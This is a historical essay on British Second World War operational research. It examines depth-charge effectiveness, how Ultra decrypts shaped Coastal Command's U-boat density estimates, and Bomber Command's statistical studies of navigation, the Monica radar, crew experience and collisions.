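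In the summer of 1943 crews took these photographs in about two-thirds of attacks, but the section could measure the results of only about a quarter. One main reason pictures from the special mirror camera failed was that they showed no U-boat. The measurable cases therefore favoured U-boats on the surface, although those were also the ones that mattered most.

After the new measurements, the section reversed one of its recommendations. In 1941 Williams had wanted the charges in a stick closer together, but in early 1943 the section recommended increasing the spacing from 36 feet to 100. Five charges 36 feet apart make a stick 144 feet long, which reaches only 72 feet either side of its centre. If the centre is 150 feet off target, every charge misses. At 100 feet apart, the same five charges reach 200 feet either way, but the gaps between them are wider. The section calculated that the change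 would raise kills from 19 per cent of attacks to 26, and the command accepted it in March 1943.

### What raised the kill rate

The command's attacks became far more deadly during the war, but the published rates do not all count the same attacks.

| Period | Attacks counted | Share that sank the U-boat | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| To mid-1941 | All | About 1% | Air Ministry |
| 1941 | On visible U-boats | 2 or 3% | Air Ministry |
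| July to December 1942 | All | 7% | Lancaster University |
| July to October 1943 | Apparently on visible U-boats | 30% | Baxter |
| 1944 | On visible U-boats | About 40% | Air Ministry |

Part of the fortyfold improvement between the first row and the last comes from leaving out the attacks on submerged U-boats. A rough conversion assumes that all the early sinkings came from the 40 per cent of attacks in which the U-boat was visible or had just dived. The 1 per cent of all attacks then becomes 2.5 per cent of those, which agrees with the second row, and the 7 per cent of late 1942 becomes about 17 per cent. On this basis, the rate rose about sevenfold by the end of 1942 and then more than doubled by 1944.

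Several changes happened during the first stage. The command reduced the setting to 50 feet by the end of 1941, but fuse errors meant the charges could explode at about 65 feet, still too deep to sink a surfaced U-boat. (The Air Ministry history omits this step and says that no setting shallower than 100 feet was then possible.) Torpex, a mixture of the explosive RDX with TNT and aluminium powder, became available for depth charges in April 1942. A fuse that worked at 25 feet arrived only in July, and by then the aircraft had also been painted white.

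Baxter puts Torpex at about 50 per cent more powerful under water than the old filling. An officer at the Ministry of Aircraft Production thought 35 per cent was the usual figure, and warned that both figures came from a few small-scale tests. A gain of 35 to 50 per cent in power would raise the chance of a kill by between 57 and 84 per cent, applying the section's square rule and the cube rule together. Of the sevenfold rise, that leaves roughly a fourfold improvement for the shallow setting and everything else that changed between 1941 and late 1942. The setting was probably the largest part of that remainder, but this estimate is rough because it rests on only two sinkings in 215 attacks. Those numbers are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 3.4 per cent, so the sevenfold rise might have been only twofold.

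Even with better records, Coastal Command had far too few sinkings to separate the effect of the Torpex filling from that of the 25-foot fuse, which followed about three months later. In early 1942 the command was using some 260 of the 250-pound charges a month, enough for around 50 attacks at about five charges each. At a kill rate of 6 or 7 per cent, that gives about three sinkings a month. Joubert, who was disappointed with both changes, guessed that the shallower setting had done at least as much good as Torpex.

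Neither of them explains the second stage, because crews were already using both in late 1942. By then the remaining problem was mainly aim. The command changed the spacing, gave crews much more practice on the bombing range and corrected their habit of aiming too far ahead. Bombsights contributed less, since crews who released by eye sank more U-boats than those who used a sight. In the summer of 1943 the Germans also made U-boats easier to hit for a while by ordering them to stay on the surface and fight back. Coastal Command lost aircraft as a result, but its crews had a target in plain view.

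Crews also became more selective about which attacks they made. *Coastal Command Tactical Instruction 41*, a later manual, treats some attacks on submerged U-boats as exceptions, such as when a U-boat threatens a convoy or the aircraft is near the end of its sortie. When crews stop making hopeless attacks, the percentage of attacks that sink a U-boat rises even if the number of sinkings doesn't.

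Popular accounts often credit the whole improvement to a change in the depth setting. HistoryNet tells an American version in which scientists recommended changing the setting from 75 feet to 25 and the attacks "instantly" became five times as lethal. A fivefold gain from the setting is roughly consistent with the British figures, but at Coastal Command it took about a year and came with a new explosive, Torpex. Baxter instead dates the command's effectiveness from the introduction of Torpex. Yet by his own figures, the lethality of attacks with Torpex was 7 per cent at the end of 1942 and, against visible U-boats, over 45 per cent by the end of the war.

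In the best-known version, written after the war, Blackett said that captured U-boat crews believed the British had a powerful new explosive, when "we had only turned a depth-setting adjuster". The prisoners were right about the explosive, which was Torpex, and the fuse needed a new mechanism before anyone could set it to 25 feet. Blackett knew about Torpex at the time. In early 1942 he urged Joubert's headquarters to press the Air Ministry "again and again" for some of the RDX it was saving for what he called its "big and beautiful bombs".

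## Decrypts and other secret intelligence in the anti-submarine studies, 1941 to 1945

Coastal Command's scientists could work out from the crews' reports why attacks on U-boats failed. To judge whether a patrol was worth flying, they also needed to know how many U-boats had been in the area, which the crews could not tell them. Some of the best evidence came from Ultra decrypts, which very few people were allowed to see.

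### Named recipients and cover stories

In May 1940, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park broke the key that the German Air Force used most often on Enigma, the German cipher machine. In October, Winston Churchill complained to General Ismay, the head of his defence office, about the "vast congregation" studying the results. Within three weeks the number of recipients was down to thirty-one, according to *Churchill and Intelligence* (Gilbert, 2010).

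Churchill added the heads of Fighter and Bomber Commands to the list, on condition that they opened the boxes themselves and told nobody who worked under them. He was strict about secrecy even within his own office. When he visited Bletchley in September 1941, his principal private secretary rode there with him but stayed outside and did not know what went on in the building.

That same month Churchill objected to a summary of decrypts about German fuel ships going to subsidiary headquarters in the Western Desert. Only the three commanders-in-chief needed it, he wrote, because they "can give orders without giving reasons." A pilot could fly where he was told without knowing the reason, but not knowing it was awkward for an analyst, who had to explain afterwards why patrols in one place found more than patrols in another.

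A commander could also betray the source by acting on it, so he needed a second, less secret source that would explain his action to the Germans. Before the German airborne attack on Crete in May 1941, General Freyberg received decrypts of the plans, with a warning not to act on them unless he had at least one other source. Gilbert writes that Freyberg had none and so could not concentrate his defences at the airfield where the Germans meant to land. But Hinsley (1992), in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, thinks the decrypts helped the defenders inflict very heavy losses on the Germans, even though the Germans won.

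In March 1943 British forces used decrypts to sink a tanker and two merchant ships bound for Tunisia. The planners had not arranged enough sightings to provide another explanation for the attack, and a decrypt soon showed that the Germans suspected a breach of security. Churchill wanted to withhold Enigma from commanders unless they used it "only on great occasions or when thoroughly camouflaged."

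Such camouflage could mislead analysts on the British side too. Suppose a headquarters sends an aircraft to "discover" a ship whose position it already knows from a decrypt. The crew honestly report a short flight and a quick sighting. An analyst who does not know about the decrypt will count this as a remarkably efficient search.

### Rodger Winn's Submarine Tracking Room

The German navy's version of Enigma was harder to break than other versions, and Bletchley could not read U-boat messages quickly enough to use them until about June 1941. The decrypts went to the Submarine Tracking Room, part of the Admiralty's Operational Intelligence Centre. The room's head, Rodger Winn, was a barrister who had joined as a civilian volunteer and then taken over from his ailing naval superior.

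Winn and about three dozen staff kept a chart of the Atlantic on a huge table. According to HistoryNet, red pins marked confirmed U-boat positions, white pins marked visual sightings, which were sometimes doubtful, and blue pins marked positions the staff had worked out from radio bearings. A staff of that size would have filled all thirty-one places, so either the limit had grown by then or it did not count the people who processed the material.

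The staff needed the other sources because the decrypts had large gaps. Patrick Beesly, Winn's deputy, describes several in Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles's *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic*. The cipher settings changed every 24 hours, and Bletchley had to break them afresh each time. A message more than 48 hours old was usually useful only as background. From November 1941 the Germans also disguised the grid references that gave U-boats' positions. Codebreaking also could not recover instructions that a captain had received in port.

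The worst gap began in February 1942, when the Atlantic U-boats changed to a new cipher, Triton, which Bletchley could not read until December. But the small ships that escorted U-boats in and out of harbour still used the older cipher, so the Tracking Room knew when boats left and returned. It also knew from the training cipher in the Baltic how fast the fleet was growing. To follow boats at sea, Winn's staff had to rely on direction-finding (taking bearings on a U-boat's radio from several stations), photographs, and Allied crews' reports of sightings and attacks.

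Even a promptly decrypted message could be badly misinterpreted. On 24 May 1943 the German navy ordered 16 U-boats to a position in a grid square that the message called "TT". Winn thought this meant an area about 200 miles east of Nova Scotia. Kenneth Knowles, who had trained under him and now ran the equivalent room in Washington, correctly placed it 600 miles southwest of the Azores, about 1,000 miles from Winn's estimate.

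The Operational Intelligence Centre sent its conclusions directly to Coastal Command and to ships at sea, and the recipients did not need to see the decrypts. Most American escort-carrier commanders had no access to Ultra. Knowles met them before they sailed and gave them his estimates. One commander said his group had based its operations completely on these estimates.

### Sightings, hours and the density of U-boats

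Coastal Command's scientists used the Admiralty's conclusions in a different way. U-boats based in France had to cross the Bay of Biscay to reach the Atlantic, and in March and October 1942 E. J. Williams wrote two reports on the patrols that hunted them there. In these he set out an equation for the number of sightings that the patrols should produce:

sightings = density of surfaced U-boats × aircraft speed × hours flown × search width

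The density is the number of U-boats on the surface per unit of area, and the product of the other three terms is the area that the aircraft have swept. If crews detected every U-boat within R miles on either side, the search width would be 2R. But they missed some, and others dived before anyone saw them, so the section measured the width. According to the Air Ministry history, the ratio of the measured width to 2R showed how well the crews were doing against the Germans' countermeasures.

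Suppose there are 10 surfaced U-boats in 100,000 square nautical miles. Aircraft fly for 1,000 hours at 120 knots with a search width of 2 miles, so they sweep 240,000 square miles and should average 24 sightings. If they make only 12, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because 12 or fewer would happen only about 0.5 per cent of the time if sightings are independent.

But the analyst cannot tell from the flight records what has changed. Half the U-boats may have gone, leaving 5 in the area, with the width still 2 miles. Or all 10 may still be there and the width may have fallen to 1 mile, perhaps because the U-boats have a new receiver that picks up the aircraft's radar in time for them to dive. Both give exactly 12 sightings. The command should fly somewhere else in the first case and change its radar or tactics in the second.

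To separate them, the analyst needs an estimate of the density that does not come from the sightings. The Admiralty supplied one for the Bay, and according to the Air Ministry history it was probably accurate to within 20 per cent at times. In the example, an estimate of 10 U-boats with that margin means between 8 and 12, so the search width is between 0.8 and 1.25 miles, plus some uncertainty because a count as small as 12 varies by chance. That is accurate enough to tell that detection has worsened, but not to judge whether a modification to the radar had improved it by 10 per cent.

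The Air Ministry history says that the Admiralty's estimates came from direction-finding, observed cycles of activity and "other information". The history was published in 1963, when the government still kept Ultra secret, so the vague wording is not surprising. The "other information" very probably included decrypts. Bletchley could read the harbour escorts' messages throughout 1942, and those messages gave the arrivals and departures needed to estimate the traffic.

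While Triton was unreadable, Winn's staff in the Tracking Room estimated the density of U-boats partly from aircraft sightings. If better German receivers had halved the sightings, the staff might have lowered their estimate of the density. A scientist who put that figure into the equation would then have concluded that the aircraft were searching as well as ever. The port movements gave some protection against this mistake, and there is no evidence that anyone made it. But a scientist could not have checked for it without knowing how the Admiralty had made its estimate.

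The danger was real, because in the autumn of 1942 the Germans fitted a receiver that could detect the older British radar, and the patrols over the Bay suffered that winter.

### The case for the Bay patrols

Williams needed the density figures for an argument about where to send aircraft. Many people outside Coastal Command thought the Bay patrols wasted aircraft that could have bombed Germany or protected convoys. He calculated in his first report that even in 1941 aircraft had attacked each U-boat about four times a year. According to the Air Ministry history, a 10 per cent increase in the efficiency of attack would therefore be enough to stop the U-boats' operations. This presumably means ten percentage points, because adding a tenth to a kill rate of 2 or 3 per cent per attack would have changed almost nothing. At 12 or 13 per cent, the Germans would have lost about 40 per cent of their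 U-boats a year.

The second report calculated how large a force the command would need to attack each U-boat once, on average, as it crossed the Bay. If the attacks are random, a U-boat still has a 37 per cent chance of escaping attack altogether (by the Poisson distribution), because others are attacked two or three times. Williams stressed that long-range aircraft with suitable radar could do the job economically.

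A government committee argued about the patrols in March 1943. John Slessor, who now led Coastal Command, decided to strengthen them, though not at the expense of convoy protection or the bombing of Germany. He had little patience with the scientists' method and later wrote that nothing could be more dangerously misleading than to think one could forecast a battle "by doing sums."

Between May and the first week of August, aircraft over the Bay and aircraft from bases in Gibraltar and French North Africa sank 28 U-boats and damaged 22, according to post-war analysis. Estimates at the time were higher. New radar that the German receivers could not detect had driven the boats to surface by day. The section had been right that the patrols were worth keeping, although night sightings never became as efficient as it had predicted.

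On 5 August the U-boats went back to crossing submerged by day. During the rest of that month 32 crossed without loss, and in October 70 crossed for the loss of one.

### Checking the estimates against Dönitz's diary

In *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay*, McCue (1990) repeated the wartime calculations with figures from the war diary of Karl Dönitz, the admiral who commanded the U-boats. He found that the patrols had been less productive than the analysts believed, especially in 1943. The analysts had not realised that U-boats were spending more of the crossing underwater, where they travelled more slowly.

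This causes two errors in opposite directions. If 60 U-boats cross in a month, and each takes five days and spends half its time on the surface, then on average 10 boats are in the Bay and 5 of them are on the surface. If the Germans then change their tactics so that a crossing takes ten days and a boat spends only 15 per cent of its time on the surface, an average of 20 are in the Bay and 3 of them are on the surface.

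An analyst who knows the number of crossings but not the new tactics will still assume 10 boats in the Bay and 5 on the surface. If he divides the sightings by the total in the Bay, the patrols will look twice as productive as they were, which is the error McCue found. If he divides by the number on the surface, he will get a search width of 1.2 miles when the true width is 2, so the crews will look worse than they were, and he may recommend replacing a radar set that works well.

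Decrypts might have revealed the change. A U-boat had to report by radio when it had cleared the Bay, so anyone who could compare that report with the date it left port could have seen that crossings were taking longer. In the first five months of 1943 Bletchley read these messages with delays of up to ten days, and in July the delay reached three weeks. That was often too late for Winn to steer a convoy out of danger, but a scientist studying three months of patrols could still have used them.

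In McCue's comparison, the Allied figures for January 1942 show an unusually large number of U-boats in the Bay, but Dönitz's diary shows that there were not many, so the patrols had been extraordinarily successful. January was also a good month for decryption, the last before Triton. McCue suggests that someone was using decrypts to send aircraft to the right places, and that the analysts received inflated figures so that they would not notice.

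The equation shows why someone might have wanted to do this. Suppose 5 U-boats are on the surface in 100,000 square miles, and secret directions send the aircraft to areas with twice the average density of U-boats. With the same amount of flying as in the earlier example, the crews make 24 sightings. An analyst who knows there are only 5 boats will calculate a search width of 4 miles, double the equipment's actual width, and start asking how that is possible. If someone tells him there are 10, he will calculate the correct width of 2 miles and have no reason to be suspicious.

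McCue offers this as a hypothesis, without a document to prove it. An ordinary mistake in the Admiralty's estimate or a lucky run of sightings could also explain one strange month. The part about directing aircraft is plausible, since the Admiralty certainly did so elsewhere. In the RAF Historical Society's *Seek and Sink* (1992), Edward Thomas, who had worked at Bletchley, recalled that Coastal Command harried U-boats near Britain in late summer 1941 because it knew their positions. Deliberately giving false figures to one's own scientists would have been far more drastic, because it would have spoiled the evidence the command needed to improve its patrols.

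### What the four scientists knew

It is hard to establish which of the scientists knew where the Admiralty's estimates came from, because for about thirty years nobody could discuss the source in print. Hinsley notes that wartime reports and early histories include Ultra's effects without acknowledging them. A report by Williams used the Admiralty's density figures and never mentioned decrypts, but this does not show that he was unaware of them.

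Blackett was the best placed of the four to know about the decrypts, because from January 1942 he worked at the Admiralty, where the Tracking Room was. The Admiralty would have had a good reason to tell him, since an adviser on the U-boat war who did not know about decrypts might have recommended something that endangered them, but this does not show that it did. Churchill did not tell his own private secretaries, who were even closer to the secret. The case that Blackett knew is weaker still for 1941, when he was at Coastal Command.

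Williams's 1942 studies depended on the Admiralty's figures for traffic through the Bay, which very probably depended in part on decrypts. He moved to the Admiralty around the end of that year. The move would have made it easier to clear him for Ultra, but neither the Air Ministry history nor Beesly's paper on the Tracking Room shows that he was cleared or ever read a decrypt.

The clearest evidence on whether Larnder knew about Ultra comes from October 1940, when he had least to do with U-boats. He ran the scientific section at Fighter Command, whose commander had just received permission to see Ultra and an order not to tell his subordinates. If the commander obeyed, Larnder did not know about it. When Larnder later took over Coastal Command's section, he inherited the density method and the Admiralty's estimates, but it is unknown whether he learned how the Admiralty made them.

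C. H. Waddington, a biologist, succeeded Larnder as head of the section and wrote its history at the end of the war. According to *Derek Law's Bibliography*, the authorities withheld the book for security reasons, and it was published only in 1973. That was a year before the Ultra secret became public, so his silence about decrypts would not show whether he knew of them. The ban does not show that he had been cleared to see them, since the book described tactics and equipment that were themselves secret.

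All four therefore probably used findings that rested partly on decrypts. Blackett probably saw the messages themselves, and Williams may have. Whether Larnder and Waddington saw them at Coastal Command is guesswork.

### The size of convoys

At the Admiralty, Blackett began a statistical study of how well ships and aircraft protected convoys, and found that the number of ships lost per convoy hardly depended on the convoy's size. McCue's review of Budiansky's *Blackett's War* reports this finding without the loss rates, so the figures here are only an illustration. If 1,200 ships have to cross the Atlantic and the average convoy loses two, then 80 ships are lost when they sail in 40 convoys of 30, and 40 are lost when they sail in 20 convoys of 60.

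This contradicted the Royal Navy's doctrine, and Blackett hesitated before recommending larger convoys. He asked himself whether he would send his children in a large or a small convoy if they had to cross to America, and decided on a large one.

Another analyst later worked out a reason for the result. Merchant ships fill the inside of a convoy, while the escorts guard its edge. If a convoy doubles in size and the ships keep the same spacing, its perimeter grows by only about 41 per cent. Two convoys with 6 escorts each use 12 in total, but a single convoy of the combined size needs only 8 or 9 for the same spacing between escorts. The Navy could use the remaining 3 or 4 to strengthen the screen.

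The main finding was based on the Navy's own records of convoys and their losses, which an analyst could read without access to Ultra. To explain the finding fully, he would also have needed to know whether U-boats found large convoys more often than small ones, and how many ships they sank once past the escorts. Decrypted sighting reports could have helped with the first question and prisoners' accounts with the second, but McCue does not mention either as a source for the study.

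Knowing about Ultra mattered for interpreting the loss records. In the second half of 1941, the Tracking Room used decrypts to route convoys around waiting U-boats. Hinsley reports that average sinkings fell from 282,000 tons a month from March to June to 120,000 tons a month from July to December, although more U-boats were at sea.

If all the small convoys had sailed in the first period and all the large ones in the second, and size had made no difference to safety, a 10 per cent risk to each ship in the first period would have fallen to about 4.3 per cent in the second. A convoy of 30 would have lost 3 ships and a convoy of 60 about 2.6. The codebreakers' work would then have made losses per convoy look almost independent of size, as Blackett found.

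Nothing suggests that the convoys divided so neatly, and the perimeter argument makes it more likely that the advantage of size was real. An analyst who knew nothing about Ultra could also have tested for the problem by comparing large and small convoys that sailed in the same month. But he would have had much more reason to run the test, and would have known which months to separate, if someone had told him when the Admiralty could read the U-boats' messages.

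McCue writes that losses fell dramatically after the Admiralty adopted larger convoys. Hinsley attributes the 1943 fall to stronger escorts, aircraft that could at last cover the middle of the Atlantic, better radar and direction-finding, and Ultra. Larger convoys probably helped too, but so much changed at once that it is impossible to tell from total losses how much.

### Protecting the source

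The authorities had good reason to fear losing Ultra. Estimates of the shipping that evasive routing saved in 1941 range from 300 ships (Thomas) to 350 (Hinsley). Thomas also links the introduction of Triton to German suspicions after that year's setbacks, including the sinking of supply ships that the British had nearly always found through Ultra. If he is right, using Ultra against those ships led to ten months in which the British could not read the Atlantic U-boats' messages.

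Historians have sometimes exaggerated what Ultra did, as Bell (2001) complains in his review of W. J. R. Gardner's *Decoding History*. According to Law, the book treats it as useful and very occasionally crucial. The British would have found it very hard to replace, which is enough to make the case for secrecy whether or not Ultra won the war.

The known scares about alerting the Germans came from how the armed forces used the decrypts. Besides the sinkings off Tunisia, the Admiralty worried about the American campaign against the submarines that refuelled other U-boats at sea. After one sinking in this campaign, Winn told Knowles that his prediction had been "too true to be good." In 1944 the First Sea Lord urged the Americans to stop attacking the refuelling meetings, but Admiral King, the commander of the United States Navy, refused. Scientists studying decrypts in England were less likely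 to alert the Germans than aircraft that repeatedly arrived at secret meetings in mid-ocean.

His reports were a more serious risk. The Air Ministry's research centre circulated them to sections overseas, and any German who obtained a monthly table giving the exact number of U-boats in the Bay would have known that something was badly wrong. But the section could have kept the exact figures at headquarters and printed rounded ones, or only the search widths it had calculated from the exact figures.

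The Admiralty could have cleared one of its own scientists and one at Coastal Command. The two scientists could have checked how the Admiralty made the density estimates, noticed when crossings took longer, and told their colleagues which months not to compare, without explaining why. Only two more people would have learned a secret that Winn's staff already knew. The Admiralty may well have cleared Blackett in this way.

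## Bomber Command's raid reports and loss records, 1941 to 1945

In the summer of 1941 D. M. Butt, an official in the War Cabinet secretariat, checked whether Bomber Command's crews had bombed the places they said they had. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had pressed for an inquiry after reconnaissance photographs showed undamaged oil plants that crews claimed to have put out of action. Butt examined 650 photographs that bombers had taken as they released their bombs between 2 June and 25 July.

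According to *Bomber Harris and Precision Bombing* (Wakelam, 2011), only one in three of the aircraft that attacked came within five miles of the target. According to the Air Ministry history, about a quarter of the bombers that claimed to have attacked their targets really did so. The two figures may cover different targets, since results were worse over the hazy industrial Ruhr. Even the five-mile standard was lenient, because a circle of that radius covers 79 square miles, and an aircraft inside it could still have bombed open fields.

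The command had already concluded in April 1940 that an average crew could not be relied on to find a target at night unless visibility was very good. Butt quantified the problem for someone who could take the result straight to the Prime Minister. Churchill then raised the findings with the Chief of the Air Staff.

The command's new ORS used navigators' logs to explain much of why crews got lost, which Butt's photographs could not show. In a sample of 178 sorties from about 30 raids in 1941, 61 per cent of navigators never fixed their position during the flight. Only 6.5 per cent obtained three or more fixes, and their radio fixes were wrong by an average of about 21 miles. The section then combined the logs with the photographs and found that, among aircraft that had certainly reached the target area, crews without a fix had searched for 19 minutes after their expected arrival time, compared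 with eight minutes for crews with three or four fixes.

### Rebuilding a raid

The section wanted to know how each raid had differed from its plan, and why. It had the crews' sortie raid reports and bombing photographs. Reconnaissance aircraft also photographed the damage in daylight, and interpreters at the Central Interpretation Unit at Medmenham wrote reports on it.

The bombing photographs needed the most work because many showed only fires, with no streets or rivers. The camera's shutter stayed open, so each fire left a track across the film as the aircraft moved. The interpreters pieced together a map of the fires from many films, then looked for fires they recognised on films that showed nothing else. This let them locate aircraft whose photographs they would once have thrown away. On some raids they plotted as many as 500 aircraft this way. The shape of the tracks also showed how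 the pilot had weaved.

The section combined the results on its minute-by-minute chart, the "Table-cloth". Suppose the chart shows that aircraft bombed the city centre for the first ten minutes, but those arriving after twenty minutes bombed three miles short. The late crews all say they aimed at green markers, and the photographs show green markers burning three miles short. So the crews aimed well, and more bombing practice would not help. The command needs to find out who dropped the green markers and why they were in the wrong place. Damage photographs alone would show only that bombs had fallen over a wide area.

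The charts were never complete. Dickins, the head of the section, wrote in his history of it, which Wakelam quotes, that the essential data were "both scanty and (when available) variously unreliable". He recognised that the aircraft he could plot might be too few, or might differ from those he could not. One obvious difference was that the aircraft he could not plot included those the Germans had shot down, which brought back no reports or photographs.

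A chart of one raid could not show whether a device reduced losses, because too few aircraft were lost in a single night, so the section had to combine records from many nights. It put the details of each flight on punched cards. A clerk converted the answers on a form into numbered codes and punched a hole for each, and Hollerith machines sorted and counted the cards. The contents list of Dickins's history, in Laurier Military History Archive's *Operational Research in Bomber Command*, lists a chapter on these machines and an appendix of forms for coding five kinds of raid report card.

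*La recherche opérationnelle au Bomber Command pendant la Seconde Guerre mondiale* (Bissonnette, 2015) reproduces a 2013 interview in which Freeman Dyson recalled that the cards held every type of data that might be useful, including details of the crew, the bombs and the damage. Dyson's collision study covered about 60,000 sorties. A clerk spending ten seconds on each form would have needed about 167 hours to go through them once, and would have had to start again for the next question.

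The cards omitted some details. If a card had one code for "attacked by fighter", the machine could count those attacks by target, month and type of aircraft, but an analyst who wanted to know which direction the attacks came from would have to read the crews' own accounts.

### Monica

Monica was a radar in the bomber's tail that squealed over the intercom when another aircraft came up close behind. Crews disliked it because it gave many false alarms, and they usually switched it off so they could hear each other. Dyson (2006) writes in *A Failure of Intelligence* that his superior, Reuben Smeed, asked him to find out whether Monica saved lives.

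He could not simply compare the loss rates of aircraft with and without the device. The command had fitted it to more of its Halifaxes than its Lancasters, and Halifaxes usually had higher losses anyway. It also tended to send the Lancasters on the more dangerous operations.

Some invented figures show the problem. On one raid, 100 Halifaxes and 200 Lancasters set out, and 8 Halifaxes and 6 Lancasters are lost. Monica is fitted to 60 of the Halifaxes and 40 of the Lancasters. If it makes no difference, the fitted aircraft should account for 60 per cent of the Halifax losses, or 4.8 aircraft, and 20 per cent of the Lancaster losses, or 1.2. That makes 6 losses among the 100 fitted aircraft and 8 among the 200 others, or rates of 6 per cent and 4 per cent. A device with no effect therefore appears to raise the loss rate by half.

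Dyson avoided this by making a separate comparison for each type of aircraft on each operation. For each group, he worked out how many fitted aircraft would have been lost if Monica had no effect, and subtracted this from the actual number lost. He then added up the differences. In the example, 6 actual losses among the fitted aircraft would correctly give a total of zero.

He also needed to know how far chance could move the total. In a group of N aircraft, of which m have the device and L are lost, the standard formula for the variance of the fitted losses is

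L × (m/N) × (1 − m/N) × (N − L)/(N − 1)

This gives variances of 1.78 for the Halifaxes and 0.94 for the Lancasters, which add up to 2.72. The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 1.6 aircraft. Even 3 losses among the fitted aircraft would be less than two standard deviations below the expected 6, so they would not be convincing evidence that Monica worked. But after 50 such nights, the expected number would be 300 and the standard deviation less than 12, so a shortfall of 25 would be hard to put down to luck.

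When Dyson added up the real figures, losses among aircraft with Monica were less than one standard deviation above the expected number. He concluded that Monica was "statistically worthless" and that the crews had been right to switch it off.

The method was sound, but his conclusion goes a little too far. He knew from the records which aircraft carried Monica, but the question was what happened when crews used it. If most crews had switched it off, the fitted aircraft would have had about the same losses as the others even if Monica was excellent when switched on. The study did show that the command was gaining nothing from fitting the device as crews then used it, which was a good reason to stop fitting it or to build a set with fewer false alarms.

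The section also compared unlike units by looking at changes over time. No. 5 Group had told its gunners to open fire first, believing this frightened fighters away. The section compared the group's records for the four months before this policy and the four months after it with No. 1 Group's records for the same periods, so that a general increase in German attacks would show up in both groups. According to the Air Ministry history, the section found that gunners who were too ready to fire had attracted more attacks, and that a small but growing number of bombers were being damaged by other bombers.

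### Novice crews

Dyson used the Monica method again to test whether experienced crews were safer. The command told new crews that their chances would improve after the first few operations. He compared experienced and inexperienced crews on the same operations and found no difference in their losses. The command never accepted this result.

The Air Ministry history reaches the opposite conclusion. After heavy Halifax losses in the autumn of 1942, the section examined how many trips pilots had made as second pilot or on easier operations before they captained an aircraft against a main target. Among the missing pilots, those with fewer than three such trips had lasted about two operations, and those with six had lasted about eight. The command therefore gave all new Halifax pilots more practice. Later reports for two of the groups again named inexperience as the main cause of losses.

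The comparison covers only pilots who went missing, so the large difference it shows may not be an effect of experience. Suppose that every pilot has a 5 per cent chance of being shot down on each operation, whatever his training. One group arrived recently and has had time for only 4 operations, while an older group has had time for 16. The missing pilots from the newer group will have lasted an average of 2.4 operations, counting the one on which they were lost, and those from the older group 7.4. If stations had recently cut back on preliminary trips, the figures in the history could have arisen in this way, with no benefit from experience. The section needed to count the operations flown by all pilots, including those who survived.

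Dyson's comparison does not have this flaw, because everyone in it flew on the same night. It could still have been distorted if the command gave experienced crews the harder jobs on a raid. The two findings also concern different periods. It is quite possible that beginners in the Halifax were in special danger in 1942, and that by the winter of 1943 German fighters were killing crews too suddenly for experience to help. Dyson's memoir does not give his counts, so it is hard to say more than that his method was better.

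### Seven collisions

The section had argued from its first months that bombers were safer flying close together. German ground controllers could direct fighters against only a few aircraft at a time, and a dense stream would overwhelm them. The crews worried about collisions, because they often saw another bomber pass dangerously close but hardly ever saw a fighter.

Before the raid on Cologne by 1,000 bombers in May 1942, Harris, the commander-in-chief, asked how many collisions to expect. The section had no recorded collisions, so it worked from the number of raids that had taken place without one. It reasoned that collisions would rise with the square of the number of aircraft passing per hour, since doubling the aircraft also doubles the number that each could hit. It predicted no more than one collision an hour. Only one aircraft was lost through a collision during the raid.

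In 1943 Smeed made Dyson responsible for studying collisions between bombers. Dyson first tried to calculate the collision rate from the density of the bomber stream, but he knew the density only to within a factor of ten. Crews reported many mid-air explosions as collisions, though most were probably single bombers breaking up. Dyson eventually trusted only the records of collisions over England and of bombers that had returned from Germany with collision damage.

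Dyson could investigate each of these cases. In one, two fast Mosquito bombers had collided over Munich although no other British aircraft were near. He questioned one of the pilots, who admitted that they had been having a mock dogfight. Dyson excluded the case, which left seven collisions between heavy bombers over Germany that both aircraft had survived.

He remembered that over England there were three fatal collisions for each one that the aircraft survived. The same ratio over Germany would mean 21 fatal collisions, with two aircraft lost in each. Collisions would then have destroyed 42 aircraft in about 60,000 sorties, or 0.07 per cent, while total losses were usually about 5 per cent.

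The ratio was the doubtful part of Dyson's estimate. The Air Ministry history says that collisions over Britain were no help because they were few and happened in quite different conditions. Dyson knew this, but he thought the differences pulled in opposite directions, since a damaged bomber had further to fly from Germany but its crew had a stronger reason not to bail out. In the last winter of the war, when the section could study collisions more easily, it found that 64 per cent of the aircraft involved in collisions over enemy territory had gone missing. If Dyson's 14 survivors were the other 36 per cent, about 25 aircraft had been lost rather than 42. With a count as small as seven, chance could also easily put the true figure anywhere between about 17 and 87.

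The Operational Research Section's official reports put the loss from collisions at no more than 0.2 per cent of sorties, or 120 aircraft in 60,000 sorties. Fighters and anti-aircraft guns were destroying many times that number, so Harris ordered the bomber streams to close up.

### "Access to all information"

The Air Ministry history describes the analysts' access to all information about past operations. Dickins wrote in his own postwar history that the command had also always welcomed frank opinions from his staff, including unsolicited ones.

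Dyson's memories are gloomier. He arrived in July 1943, aged 19, and worked in a trailer behind the headquarters. He writes that the command did not like civilians wandering around the squadrons collecting information, so most of his colleagues stayed in their offices. In the 2013 interview he also said he knew little about the work of many of the people around him.

These accounts are mostly compatible, because Dickins and the Air Ministry were describing what the section as a whole could see. Some of its staff worked with the bomber groups as scientific observers to collect data on the spot, and from February 1943 trained engineers in each group inspected damaged aircraft and helped fill in the damage reports. A junior statistician like Dyson saw very little of this, though he did manage to interview the pilot from Munich.

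Colleagues sometimes did not know about each other's work because it was deliberately kept secret. Dyson's friend Sebastian Pease spent much of early 1944 with a squadron that was training to imitate an invasion fleet on German radar, and did not tell him about it until fifty years later. Dyson did not need to know about it for his work on losses, and the deception would have failed if the Germans had heard of it. Everyday security was much looser. According to the interview in Bissonnette, Dyson could take some reports marked "Secret" home if he asked.

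The rules for interviewing evaders also let Smeed and Dyson ask what they needed to know. Evaders were airmen who had been shot down over occupied countries and had found their way back to Britain, as about 1 per cent did. Smeed and Dyson were not supposed to ask how these men had returned, presumably to protect the people who had hidden them, but they were free to ask how the Germans had shot the men down.

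A more damaging restriction concerned H2S, a radar that showed the navigator a rough picture of the ground below. In the spring of 1943 crews failed to recognise even Hamburg and Wilhelmshaven on its screen. The obvious remedy was to photograph the screen over many German towns so that others could learn what each one looked like. The section had access to every existing record of past operations, but security rules prohibited anyone from taking the photographs it needed until the end of 1943.

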